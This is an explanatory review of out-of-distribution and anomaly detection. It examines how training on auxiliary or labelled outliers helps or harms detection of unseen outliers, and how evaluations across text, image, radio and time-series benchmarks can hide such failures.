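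A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector. Many detectors average these vectors over the whole text, which can hide an anomaly. Suppose ID texts contain the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and outliers contain (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both average to (0, 0). AP-OOD, the paper's detector, instead takes several weighted averages of the token vectors, using learned weights, and adds up their squared distances from the corresponding averages for the ID data.

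When outliers are available, AP-OOD converts the total squared distance *d*² into an ID probability:

*p*(ID|*x*) = exp(−*d*²)

A text with *d*² = 0.1 has an ID probability of 0.90, and one with *d*² = 3 has an ID probability of 0.05. AP-OOD then trains with the binary discriminator's loss, which lowers *d*² for ID texts and raises it for outliers, without changing the language model.

The detector trained on 100,000 ID texts. As the number of auxiliary outliers rose from zero to 10,000, its average FPR95 fell from 4.67% to 0.11%, and its FPR95 on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* fell from 12.88% to 0.05%. Three methods, including AP-OOD and a simple binary discriminator, detected Reddit posts and dialogues almost perfectly with as few as eight outliers.

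How much the labels helped depended on how well the developers could do without them. Deep SVDD, the best competing method that used no outliers, had an average FPR95 of 27.84%, and AP-OOD removed most of that error without training on outliers. With 10,000 outliers, the simple discriminator reached 0.97%, better than AP-OOD without them. But the version of AP-OOD trained without outliers still depended partly on labels, because Hofmann and colleagues used auxiliary outliers to choose its settings.

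The results for translation were less consistent. For an English-to-French translation model, the detector was trained with 100,000 auxiliary outliers from ParaCrawl, another collection of web text. The table gives FPR95 on five of the eight test collections for detection based on the vectors of the input text.

| Test collection | No outliers in training | 100,000 auxiliary outliers |
|---|---|---|
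| Koran | 91.07% | 11.63% |
| Film and television subtitles | 66.35% | 29.25% |
| News discussions (development set) | 87.85% | 49.03% |
| Medical texts | 61.55% | 79.79% |
| Legal texts | 89.19% | 95.91% |
| Average of all eight | 75.25% | 49.40% |

Adding outliers improved AP-OOD's average by about 26 points, but the detector accepted more medical and legal texts than before. For medical texts, the AUROC rose slightly, from 80.16% to 81.28%, so the harm was near the usual threshold. The three other detectors trained with the same outliers also accepted about 96% or more of the legal texts, so the problem wasn't limited to AP-OOD. Hofmann and colleagues warn that the auxiliary data determine the shape of the boundary between ID and OOD, which may not suit the outliers that the system meets.

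## Experiments with outliers unlike those in training

Image detectors show the same pattern as AP-OOD did on legal and medical texts, with a much wider gap, which suggests that the problem is not specific to translation data. Bitterwolf and colleagues used CIFAR-10, the ten kinds of animal and vehicle, as ID data and OpenImages, a large and varied collection of photographs, as training outliers. They tested each detector on held-out OpenImages pictures and on seven collections not used in training or tuning. The table gives FPR95 for all of these except two sets of artificial noise, which every outlier-trained detector in the table rejected perfectly.

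| Test outliers | Plain classifier | Discriminator sharing the classifier's network | Discriminator with its own network | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages, held out | 63.71% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 3.46% |
| Classrooms | 50.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Celebrity faces | 76.00% | 0.87% | 8.68% | 0.45% |
| House numbers | 47.87% | 4.65% | 6.21% | 9.58% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.44% | 53.93% | 65.77% | 42.33% |
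| CIFAR-100 | 60.43% | 77.50% | 83.79% | 54.05% |

The shared discriminator made almost no mistakes on pictures like its training outliers. But on CIFAR-100, whose classes closely resemble those of CIFAR-10, it did worse than a plain classifier trained without outliers, and the separate discriminator did worse still.

The formula for the ideal discriminator predicts much of this, because it compares how common an image is among the ID data with how common it is among the training outliers. A tiny CIFAR-100 picture of a camel probably has more in common with CIFAR-10's horses than with a typical OpenImages photograph, so it gets a high ID score. The discriminator can separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages without learning the features that distinguish camels from horses. Sharing a network with the classifier helps a little, since the classifier has to learn to recognize horses.

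The source of the pictures may matter as well as their content. The shared discriminator failed to beat the plain classifier only on CIFAR-100 and 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which both CIFAR sets come. It may have learned partly to recognise how the CIFAR pictures were gathered and shrunk. This is only a suspicion, because Bitterwolf and colleagues judged that OpenImages met their conditions for avoiding such shortcuts.

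Including the classifier's confidence in the score removes most of the damage. Multiplying the shared discriminator's output by the top class probability lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 77.50% to 58.80% and raised it on OpenImages only to 0.61%. Outlier exposure, which combines discrimination and classifier confidence in a similar way, did best on CIFAR-100, but it improved on the plain classifier by only about six points.

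Swapping the two datasets removed even that gain. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the plain classifier accepted 80.55% of the outliers, outlier exposure accepted 84.64%, and the shared discriminator accepted 95.25%, about the same as the 95% expected from random scores.

### Closer and more distant training outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 Million Tiny Images as the training outliers. On CIFAR-100, the shared discriminator's FPR95 fell from 77.50% with OpenImages to 24.70%. They also dropped one step of image augmentation, but the plain classifier scored about the same without it (62.91%). The choice of outliers mattered far more than the choice of method. The shared discriminator, outlier exposure and energy training all scored between 24% and 31% with the tiny images, and between 54% and 78% with OpenImages.

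Training on tiny images, the closer collection, also helped with more distant outliers. The discriminator trained on tiny images accepted 25.58% of OpenImages pictures, while the one trained on OpenImages accepted 53.93% of tiny images.

These results are weaker evidence about unseen outliers because the training outliers come from the same collection as CIFAR-100. Even a shared source doesn't guarantee success. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the discriminator trained on tiny images accepted 82.47% of CIFAR-10 pictures, slightly more than the plain classifier's 81.97%. CIFAR-10's cars and lorries may be too close to CIFAR-100's classes, which include buses and pickup trucks. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images have withdrawn it because it contains offensive pictures, and Bitterwolf and colleagues had not found a replacement that works as well.

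At the opposite extreme, they trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The shared discriminator separated CIFAR-10 from held-out house numbers perfectly, with an FPR95 of 0% and an AUROC of 100%. On the other seven collections, its FPR95 averaged 72.95%, compared with about 66% for the plain classifier. Its AUROC was close to chance on OpenImages, at 48.61%, and only 37.27% on classrooms, so it usually ranked a classroom above a CIFAR-10 picture. It also accepted every image of uniform noise.

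A network can probably tell house numbers from animals and vehicles by one or two cues, and training then gives it no pressure to learn anything else. The discriminator did reject smooth, blurry noise well (5.81%), perhaps because such noise shares a cue with house numbers.

Adding the classifier's confidence lowered the average FPR95 from 72.95% to 46.27%, but more than half of that improvement came from uniform noise, where FPR95 fell from 100% to 0%. On OpenImages, the combined score accepted 66.50% of the outliers, almost the same as the plain classifier's 66.38%. The confidence term kept the discriminator from making detection worse there, but the house numbers did not improve it.

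### Labelled anomalies that resemble the normal data

Close training outliers can also do harm. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) compared detectors trained only on normal data with versions also trained on one kind of labelled anomaly. Its main example uses Deep SVDD, which trains a network to place normal examples close to a fixed point and scores an input by its distance from that point. The supervised version, Deep SAD, also pushes labelled anomalies away from the point.

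One dataset was Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grayscale pictures of clothing, shoes and bags in ten classes. Tops were the normal class. The researchers trained the supervised detector on 6,000 tops and 600 pictures from one other class, then tested it on each remaining class separately. They set the threshold so that 5% of tops raised false alarms, and measured recall, the share of anomalies detected, which equals 100% minus FPR95. The table shows average recall over 100 runs.

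| Anomaly in the test | No anomalies in training | Shirts in training | Sneakers in training | Half shirts, half sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
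| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Training on shirts made the detector very good at detecting pullovers and coats, which it had never seen. But the detector also lost most of its ability to detect boots, although boots look nothing like tops and it had caught 92% of them without this training. Training on sneakers, which are much easier to tell from tops than shirts are, improved detection of other footwear and bags and left the rest almost unchanged.

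Ye and colleagues suggest that training anomalies close to the normal data cause larger changes in the scores, and that these changes affect unseen anomalies unevenly. For example, a network trained to separate shirts from tops might rely on long sleeves. Pullovers and coats have them but boots don't, so boots could end up nearer the normal point than before. Training with sneakers instead would require less change, because they already lie further from the tops.

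A moderate change in scores can cause such a fall in recall. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and boots score 2 points higher on average with the same spread. Then 64% of boots score above the 5% threshold. If training on shirts lowers the boots' average by 1 point, only 26% score above it.

The same thing happened with radio signals. Ye and colleagues used recordings of a mobile-phone frequency band, with two narrowband and two wideband attacks as anomalies. Deep SVDD caught 99% of both wideband attacks but almost none of the narrowband ones. After training on one narrowband attack, Deep SAD caught at least 93% of both narrowband attacks, but only 50% of one wideband attack and 38% of the other.

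In the radio data, a developer who labeled the anomalies that the current detector missed, which seems the sensible choice, would have improved detection of those anomalies but caused the detector to miss others. Adding examples of anomalies that the detector already catches may protect against this. In the clothing data, mixing sneakers with the shirts restored the detection of boots to 95%, but recall for trousers, which are unlike both shirts and sneakers, fell further to 5%.

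The size of the effect also depends on the detector. Ye and colleagues tested autoencoders, which are networks that compress and rebuild an input. A large rebuilding error is a sign of an anomaly. With shirts as the training anomalies, the supervised autoencoder's recall fell from 98% to 90% on boots and from 59% to 7% on trousers.

### New attacks and new colours

Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues (2014), in *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection*, argue that a detector for changing threats should start from a model of normal data and use labels to adjust it. They illustrate this with artificial two-dimensional data. The training data contain two normal clusters and one small anomaly cluster, and two more anomaly clusters appear only in the test data.

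When training and test data came from the same clusters, a supervised support vector machine clearly beat an unsupervised detector. When the test data included new clusters, the support vector machine did worse than the unsupervised detector at every share of labels tested. The unsupervised detector itself had a detection rate of only about 40%. The proposed method, SSAD, beat both.

SSAD encloses the normal data in a sphere and scores an input by

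*f*(*x*) = ‖φ(*x*) − *c*‖² − *R*²

where φ(*x*) is a fixed transformation of the input, *c* is the sphere's centre and *R* its radius. A positive score means that the input lies outside and counts as an anomaly. Training looks for a small sphere that contains most of the unlabelled examples, with penalties for labelled normal examples outside it and labelled anomalies inside it. A new cluster can therefore count as anomalous without resembling any labelled anomaly, as long as it falls outside the sphere.

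A further experiment tested SSAD on ten days of web traffic from a research institute, mixed with real attacks from 27 classes. Each detector was trained on 966 normal connections and 34 attacks, and no class of attack appeared in both the training and test data. Detection was scored by AUROC at false-alarm rates of up to 1%. All the methods detected ordinary attacks equally well, with or without labels, because these attacks already stood out from normal traffic.

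The labels became useful when the researchers disguised the attacks by adding common web headers. The unsupervised detector's score dropped to 70%, but SSAD separated disguised attacks from normal traffic almost perfectly with labels for a random 15% of the training data, or about 150 connections, of which about five would be attacks.

So a few labelled attacks can help with attacks from other classes. But all the disguised attacks used the same simple disguise, so the training attacks may have given more information about the test attacks than the separation of classes implies. This experiment also didn't include an ordinary supervised classifier, so the only evidence that such a classifier fails on new anomalies comes from the artificial clusters.

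Görnitz and colleagues reduced the number of labels further by choosing which connections to label. Their rule favours connections that lie close to the sphere's surface and have few labelled normal examples among their neighbours, so that the expert sees uncertain cases and unexplored clusters first. With it, SSAD needed labels for only 3% of the training data. For developers worried about unseen outliers, searching for unfamiliar clusters is probably a better use of an expert's time than labelling more examples of a kind they already have.

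A later test, in *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024), used handwritten digits in seven colours. Red digits and the digit one in any colour were normal, and every other combination was an anomaly. A two-class network reached an AUROC of 98% when trained with coloured handwritten letters as auxiliary outliers, but 75% when its only training outliers were blue anomalies, even though these were true examples of what it was supposed to detect.

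If the test contained all six anomalous colours in equal numbers and the network ranked the blue digits perfectly, its AUROC on the other five colours was only about 70%. The training data did not determine how the network should score a cyan 5, because the normal examples included cyan 1s and red 5s, and the outliers were all blue.

To see what each network had learned, Liznerski and colleagues trained a second model to alter anomalies just enough for the network to accept them as normal. For the network trained on letters, the altered digits turned red or became ones, which matches the correct rule. For the network trained on blue anomalies, the method roughly worked on a blue zero, but the altered versions of a cyan five and a yellow eight did not look normal. The researchers conclude that this network had learned to treat blue as the sign of an anomaly.

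The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of auxiliary outliers, because the researchers had coloured the letters in the same seven colours as the digits. They knew which kinds of variation to expect and included them in the training set. A developer who didn't know that colour mattered might have used grey letters.

### When training outliers carry over to new kinds

Training on broad outliers often works on new collections. Another experiment by Bitterwolf and colleagues used nine groups of animals from ImageNet as the ID data and ImageNet's remaining classes as the training outliers. The table gives FPR95 on three separate collections.

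| Test outliers | Plain classifier | Shared discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 73.20% | 0.04% |
| Aircraft | 50.23% | 0.24% |
| Flowers | 60.11% | 10.10% |

The test pictures come from collections not used in training, but most of the kinds of object they show were. ImageNet has several classes of car and aeroplane but very few of flowers, which may be why flowers were the hardest.

In a harder case, Liznerski and colleagues used photographs of German traffic signs, treating one group of signs, such as speed limits, as normal and the rest as anomalies. The training outliers were images of animals, plants and objects from CIFAR-100, which has no traffic sign class. The two-class network had an average AUROC of 94.3% over ten choices of normal signs, compared with 58.2% for Deep SVDD trained without outliers.

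This result is better than one would expect from the theory. A network could separate speed limit signs from animals just by recognising signs, and it would then accept every other sign too. Evidently it learned something more specific about the normal signs. But an AUROC of 94.3% is compatible with almost any FPR95, so the result doesn't show how many wrong signs the network would accept at the usual threshold. Deep SVDD is also a weak baseline here, so the comparison doesn't show whether a better detector would need the outliers.

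The variety of the normal data may also matter. The same network's AUROC averaged 96.0% when one CIFAR-10 class was normal, the other nine were anomalies and CIFAR-100 provided the training outliers. It fell to 93.8% with combinations of several normal classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues' discriminator had to accept all ten classes at once, so an unfamiliar object was more likely to resemble one of them. Liznerski and colleagues' CIFAR outliers also came from the same source as the normal pictures, so the network couldn't separate the two by their origin.

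Liznerski and colleagues also cite earlier work in which hypersphere classification, another method that gathers normal data around a point, was less sensitive than other methods to the choice of auxiliary outliers. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that this robustness has limits. In their clothing experiment, with shirts as the training anomalies, hypersphere classification's recall on boots was 27%, no better than Deep SAD's 29%. The fixed point doesn't protect a deep network as the sphere seems to protect SSAD. One possible reason is that labels move SSAD's sphere but leave its transformation φ fixed, whereas in a deep network they also change the features.

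How closely unseen outliers resemble the labelled ones is a better guide to whether they will be detected than the number of labelled outliers. Eight web texts were enough for AP-OOD to recognise Reddit posts, which suggests that a few outliers can be enough when the unseen kinds differ from the ID data in the same way. In Ye and colleagues' satellite pictures, where very damp grey soil was normal, training on red soil improved Deep SAD's recall on all four unseen kinds of ground. Recall on soil with vegetation stubble, for example, rose from 40% to 76%, but training on damp grey soil, the class most like the normal one, lowered it to 19%.

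Outliers are usually classed as near or far by their distance from the ID data, but for a detector trained on outliers, their distance from the training outliers matters too. Near outliers in image benchmarks are typically photographs of other objects, so they resemble photographic training outliers more than far outliers such as digits or textures do. This may be why standard outlier exposure did worse on far outliers than on near ones in Wan and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, and why methods that use no training outliers beat Wan and colleagues' method only on the far outliers of ImageNet-200.

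### Choosing or inventing training outliers

Some methods try to make better use of a limited outlier collection. Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) note in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* that outlier exposure is sensitive to the quality and diversity of the outliers. They describe later methods, such as MixOE, that blend examples to cover more of the boundary between ID and OOD data. Blending can fill the space between known examples, but it can't supply a kind of variation that none of them has, so blending blue digits can't produce a yellow one.

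Their own detector, HyperTF, suggests that good features can matter more than auxiliary outliers. It processes each signal as a sequence over time and as a set of frequencies, then scores it by how far its learned features are from those of the training data. On near outliers from a large archive of single-channel recordings, its AUROC was 93.94% without auxiliary outliers and 94.11% with them. FPR95 fell only from 12.91% to 12.56%.

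Much of that archive's difficulty can be removed without training on outliers. On the same near outliers, an ordinary classifier's highest class probability had an AUROC of 54.45%, while the Mahalanobis distance reached 91.90%. Comparing outlier training only with the highest class probability would therefore credit the outliers with a gain that a better score could provide by itself.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) use no collected outliers in *BootOOD*. They argue that an outside collection rarely reflects the outliers that occur in use, and that training on it can lower a classifier's accuracy on ID data. The effect on accuracy depends on the method. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with OpenImages, the plain classifier was right on 95.16% of ID pictures, compared with 95.06% for the one trained with outlier exposure and 95.28% for the one sharing a network with the discriminator.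 Only energy training lowered accuracy much, to 94.13% on CIFAR-10 and to 73.47% on CIFAR-100, where the plain classifier reached 77.16%.

BootOOD makes artificial outliers by mixing the features of two ID examples from different classes:

*h*(mixed) = λ*h*(1) + (1 − λ)*h*(2)

where *h*(1) and *h*(2) are the two feature vectors and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The method relies on a regularity called neural collapse. Late in training, the features of each class gather around their average, and the class averages lie at nearly equal distances from a common centre, spread as far apart as possible. With ten classes at distance 1, the point halfway between two class averages lies at a distance of

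√[(1 − 1/9)/2] = 0.67

from the centre. A mixture of two classes therefore lies further in than real ID examples. BootOOD trains an additional output to reinforce this difference, in the hope that a real near outlier, such as an unfamiliar animal that resembles two known ones, will also end up nearer the centre.

Wang and colleagues report that BootOOD beats other methods trained without outliers and is competitive with the best outlier-trained methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. Making artificial outliers by mixing classes avoids a mismatched outlier collection, but it assumes that real outliers lie between classes. A foreign sign that closely resembles exactly one German sign would not lie between two classes, so the artificial outliers would be as unrepresentative of it as house numbers.

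### How an evaluation can hide the failure

The most obvious mistake is to test a detector on held-out examples of its training outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues' discriminator, trained with house numbers as outliers, scored perfectly on this test but was nearly useless. The held-out score doesn't show whether a detector has learned what the ID data look like or only a single trait of the outliers.

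A fairer test needs at least three datasets: the ID data, one collection of outliers for training and tuning, and a different collection of outliers for the final measurement. A developer who tunes on the test outliers has effectively trained on them. Bitterwolf and colleagues used their test collections for neither training nor tuning, and they excluded the training collection from their averages.

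Testing on one unseen collection is not enough to evaluate a detector. After training on OpenImages, the shared discriminator had an FPR95 of 0% on classrooms and 77.50% on CIFAR-100. Its average over the seven unseen collections was 19.56%, compared with 53.01% for the plain classifier, but on the two hardest, CIFAR-100 and 80 Million Tiny Images, the average rose from 56.9% to 65.7%. The overall average hides this rise because four of the seven collections were noise, classrooms and faces, which the discriminator rejected almost perfectly.

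The average is even more misleading in Ye and colleagues' clothing data. Training the detector on shirts as well as tops raised recall on coats by 78 points and lowered recall on boots by 63, but mean recall over the eight kinds of anomaly that were in neither training set rose only from 38% to 40%.

Reporting each kind separately solves this, and a few dozen boots would be enough to notice a fall from 92% to 29%. Smaller differences are harder to measure. Ye and colleagues prove that the number of test examples sufficient to estimate a difference in recall to within ε grows in proportion to 1/(α²ε²), where α is the share of anomalies in the test data. Halving either the margin of error or the share of anomalies therefore quadruples that number. The larger obstacle is that the test has to contain boots, and a developer who had thought of boots could have put them in the training set.

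Training and test outliers can come from the same source even when they share no pictures, and this kind of overlap is less obvious. Hendrycks and colleagues removed CIFAR pictures from their tiny images, and Zhang and colleagues forbid shared classes, but neither rule prevents a common source. A detector trained on tiny images and tested on CIFAR-100 is tested on new pictures from the same source, with the same size, blur and style. Such a test may be realistic for a developer who will collect outliers with the same cameras that the system uses, but it is probably too optimistic for one who relies on a public image collection.

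Lunardi and colleagues raise a related objection to earlier tests on time series, which hold out some classes of a dataset and use them as outliers. The ID and OOD signals then come from the same sensors and are prepared in the same way, so these tests leave out the changes in equipment and environment that occur in practice. Lunardi and colleagues instead take the outliers from other datasets, but a detector can then succeed by recognising a different sensor without detecting that the activity or illness is new. A system that will encounter both new classes and new equipment needs both tests, because they measure different abilities.

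## Experiments with gaps in the in-distribution data

A detector can also make the opposite mistake and reject an input it should accept. This tends to happen when the ID training data contain few or no inputs of that kind.

The usual threshold does little to reveal such mistakes. It is set to accept 95% of held-out ID inputs, so a detector could reject every example of a sign that makes up 1% of the data and still meet that target. If nobody photographed signs in snow, the held-out images won't include any either, and the measured rejection rate will stay at 5% however many snowy signs the detector would reject in use.

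The simplest gap is a rare class, such as a sign that appears in only a few training images. A familiar class can also appear under changed conditions, for example in fog, through a new camera or on another hospital's scanner. Hodge and colleagues call this covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not. They list causes such as blurred images from a faulty camera and heavier rain than the designers expected. The data may also lack a whole region of the intended domain, often because collecting examples would be too expensive or dangerous.

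### Rare classes

In a long-tailed dataset, a few classes have many examples and the others have few. The imbalance ratio is the number of examples in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest. If the ratio is 100 and the largest class has 5,000 images, the smallest has 50.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained detectors on CIFAR-10 and on a long-tailed version with an imbalance ratio of 100. The training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images. The table gives averages over six collections of test outliers. The rejection rate is the share of ID images that a detector rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the outliers.

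| Detector | ID images rejected, balanced | ID images rejected, long-tailed | AUROC, balanced | AUROC, long-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 52.52% | 66.07% | 85.86% | 72.28% |
| Outlier exposure | 14.59% | 34.80% | 96.68% | 89.92% |
| Energy training | 14.80% | 40.88% | 96.59% | 89.31% |
| Background class, trained on the hardest outliers | 14.95% | 29.03% | 96.92% | 92.89% |

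Training on outliers still helped, but the rejection rates of all three outlier-trained detectors at least roughly doubled. With an imbalance ratio of 50, outlier exposure rejected 24.73% of ID images, about midway between its results on the other two datasets. Some of the increase may be due to having less training data rather than to imbalance, because a long-tailed subset of CIFAR-10 has fewer images in total and the comparison doesn't include a balanced set of the same size.

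The ID test images were balanced, so rare classes counted as much as common ones. If the rare classes were also rare in use, the overall rejection rate would look better, but the detector would be no better at recognising them.

Wang and colleagues plotted the network's features after outlier exposure. Aeroplanes, cars and birds, which were common in training, lay well apart from the outliers, but horses and ships, which were rare, overlapped heavily with them. On balanced data, the outliers were well separated from all ten classes.

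Even an ideal detector underestimates the ID probability of a class that is rare in the training data and resembles the training outliers, as with the rare European sign. If the class becomes 20 times rarer, an ID probability of 0.90 falls to 0.31. In a ten-class network trained with outlier exposure, the ideal score would then fall from about 0.87 to 0.36, even if the network still assigned the class a 95% probability given that the image was ID.

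Real networks also have little chance to learn what a rare class looks like. Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks therefore make low-confidence predictions for rare classes, as outlier exposure trains them to do for outliers.

Standard remedies for imbalance did not solve the problem. Outlier exposure produced a rejection rate of 34.80% without them, and rates of 33.80% to 37.09% when combined with three of them, one of which gives rare classes more weight in training.

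Wang and colleagues' own method, PASCL, instead adds a loss that separates rare classes from outliers in the feature space. For each rare-class example *x*, it is

average over *p* of −log {exp[*z*(*x*)·*z*(*p*)/τ] / sum over *a* of exp[*z*(*x*)·*z*(*a*)/τ]}

Here *z* is a feature vector, *p* runs over other examples of the same class, and *a* runs over all other rare-class examples and the outliers. The constant τ is 0.1. If *x* has a similarity of 0.8 to another horse and 0.7 to an outlier, and there are no other examples, the loss is 0.31. If training lowers the outlier similarity to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.007.

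The loss leaves out common classes, which are easy to separate and would otherwise dominate it. It also doesn't pull the outliers together, since they may have nothing in common. Afterwards, a second set of normalisation layers and a second output layer are trained on ID data alone and replace the original ones for classification.

PASCL improved classification much more than detection. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, it raised accuracy on rare classes to 36.26%, from 20.90% with outlier exposure, while accuracy on common classes barely changed. But the share of ID images rejected fell only from 88.22% to 87.53%. On long-tailed CIFAR-10, that share fell from 34.65% to 33.36% on average over six runs, a small drop given that it had risen by roughly 20 points when the data became unbalanced.

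### Changed conditions that count as in-distribution

A full-spectrum test adds images of known classes under changed conditions to the ID test set and keeps the same outliers. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues added ImageNet-C, which contains images with noise, blur and other corruptions; ImageNet-R, which contains images of the classes in other styles; and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set.

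The AUROC of most detectors on near outliers fell by more than ten points. With the highest class probability as the score, AUROC fell from 76.02% to 60.79% on near outliers and from 85.23% to 72.32% on far outliers. MOS, which sorts images into broad groups before choosing a class, had the smallest drop on near outliers, from 72.85% to 66.17%. These ImageNet tests included no detectors trained on outliers, so they don't show whether labelled outliers make the drop smaller or larger.

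The combined AUROC understates the problem because it is a weighted average of the AUROCs on the changed and unchanged ID images. If about half of the ID test images were changed, the AUROC for those images alone was about 46% on near outliers. The detector would then have ranked a changed picture of a known class below a picture of an unknown class slightly more often than above it.

Whether these rejections are mistakes depends on the detector's purpose. Zhang and colleagues, who count a blurry dog as ID, object that rejecting it wastes the classifier's ability to handle such changes. But the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.18% on the standard test images to 54.35% on the mixed set. If the detector is meant to withhold unreliable answers, many of the rejections were justified.

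Training on a wider range of images helped with near outliers. For SHE, a score based on stored features of the training data, the full-spectrum AUROC on near outliers rose from 61.21% to 69.66% when the classifier was trained with AugMix, which uses blends of altered copies of the training images. On far outliers, SHE's AUROC stayed at about 83%. Altered copies are an easy way to fill gaps in the ID data, but only for changes that a developer knows how to imitate.

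Recent work has not settled whether changed images count as ID or OOD. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) ran full-spectrum tests, which count them as ID, and the older method ASH beat the paper's new method there. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also counted images from ObjectNet, a collection with changed conditions, as ID in one of its setups. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) instead includes ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R among the shifts its detector should catch.

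*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also treats ImageNet-R as OOD. It adapted CLIP, the model trained on image-text pairs, with one or four images per class, but the extra images did not consistently improve detection. The paper suggests that the adapted model generalises so well that it confidently assigns changed images to known classes. In a full-spectrum test, accepting those images would count as correct, so results under one labelling rule may not apply to a detector whose labels follow the other.

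### SCONE

Outlier training can be especially harmful when the training outliers include altered images of known classes. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, using a set of unlabelled images like those a system might collect in use. The set was 50% CIFAR-10 pictures with added noise, 40% clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 10% outliers. The experiment also included a separate set of clean, labelled pictures.

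The next table shows results with two kinds of outlier, house numbers and scenes. In each case, the unlabelled pile and the test set contained the same kind. WOODS is an earlier method for learning from unlabelled piles, and SCONE is Bai and colleagues' modification of it.

| Method | Noisy pictures classified correctly (house numbers in pile) | FPR95, house numbers | Noisy pictures classified correctly (scenes in pile) | FPR95, scenes |
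|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, energy score | 75.05% | 35.59% | 75.05% | 40.14% |
| Outlier exposure on the pile | 37.61% | 0.84% | 35.98% | 27.02% |
| Energy training on the pile | 20.74% | 0.86% | 19.86% | 23.89% |
| WOODS | 52.76% | 2.11% | 54.58% | 30.48% |
| SCONE | 84.69% | 10.86% | 85.21% | 37.56% |

Outlier exposure detected house numbers almost perfectly but halved the classifier's accuracy on noisy pictures. It had trained the network to spread its predictions evenly across the classes for every picture in the pile, including noisy cars and horses. FPR95 doesn't show this damage because Bai and colleagues set the threshold on clean pictures. Accuracy on clean pictures doesn't show it either, because it was 94.68%, close to the plain classifier's 94.84%.

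WOODS trains the network to give as much of the pile as possible an energy above zero, which marks it as OOD. The network must also keep most of the clean ID pictures below zero. The easiest way to do both is to draw the boundary tightly around the clean pictures, which leaves the noisy ones outside.

SCONE requires most clean pictures to have an energy below a negative margin η, for example −10. This pushes the boundary away from them and makes room for noisy versions. For a simplified classifier with two classes, Bai and colleagues prove that the margin can protect changed images. Let *f* be the difference between the two logits. If every ID picture has an energy below η, then

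|*f*| > −2η − 2 log 2

With η = −10, the logits of every clean picture differ by more than 18.6. A noisy version keeps the correct class if the noise changes *f* by less than that. With η = 0, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The proof assumes that the changed picture's features are close to those of a clean picture of the same class, which may not hold for severe changes.

SCONE recovered the drop in accuracy and exceeded the plain classifier's, but it lost much of the benefit of training on outliers. On scenes, its FPR95 was less than three points below the plain classifier's. On house numbers, a Mahalanobis detector trained without outliers had an FPR95 of 12.89%, close to SCONE's 10.86%. In a larger test with 100 ImageNet classes, SCONE raised accuracy on noisy images from WOODS's 44.46% to 65.34%, but it also raised FPR95 on photographs of plants from 10.50% to 27.13%.

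The harm also depended on the kind of change. When frosted-glass blur replaced the noise, WOODS classified 38.22% of the altered pictures correctly and SCONE 69.32%. With changed brightness, both classified about 95% correctly, which left little room for the margin to improve accuracy.

SCONE cannot fill a gap in the labeled data if the unlabeled data has the same gap. When the unlabeled data contained no noisy pictures, SCONE classified 76.52% of noisy test pictures correctly and WOODS 76.44%. SCONE's accuracy rose to 78.27% when 10% of the unlabeled data was noisy pictures, and to 84.69% when 50% was. A carmaker that collects its unlabeled data in summer would therefore gain little for winter driving. Giving more weight to rare examples doesn't help with such a gap either, because there are no examples to weight.

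### Shortcuts between datasets

Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that separates the training data but has little to do with the task. A two-class detector could rely on differences in resizing, as Bitterwolf and colleagues warned, or on differences in compression or background.

The noisy pictures in the SCONE experiment, for example, show the same ten classes as the clean pictures, so only the noise distinguishes the two groups. With house numbers as the outliers, the detector without a margin marked 58.49% of the pile as OOD, although only 10% of the pile consisted of outliers. If it marked all the outliers and 5% of the clean pictures, it must have marked about 93% of the noisy ones. With a margin of −10, it marked only 17.30% of the pile. Bai and colleagues choose the margin by looking for such a sudden drop, a method that requires no labels for the pile.

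In this experiment, rejecting noise lowered the network's training loss. The same is true for an ordinary supervised detector if its ID images come from one camera and its outliers from another. If content and camera are independent within each training set, the odds from the two multiply.

| Image | ID odds from content | ID odds from camera | Combined ID odds | ID probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
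| German sign, outliers' camera | 20 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 50 | 0.02 |
| Foreign sign, car's own camera | 1 to 20 | 1,000 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 0.98 |

The detector rejects the German sign and accepts the foreign one, even though every training label was correct. A hospital would face the same problem if it took its ID scans from its own machine and its examples of unfamiliar diseases from elsewhere. The detector could learn to recognise the hospital's machine and then reject ordinary scans after the hospital replaced that machine.

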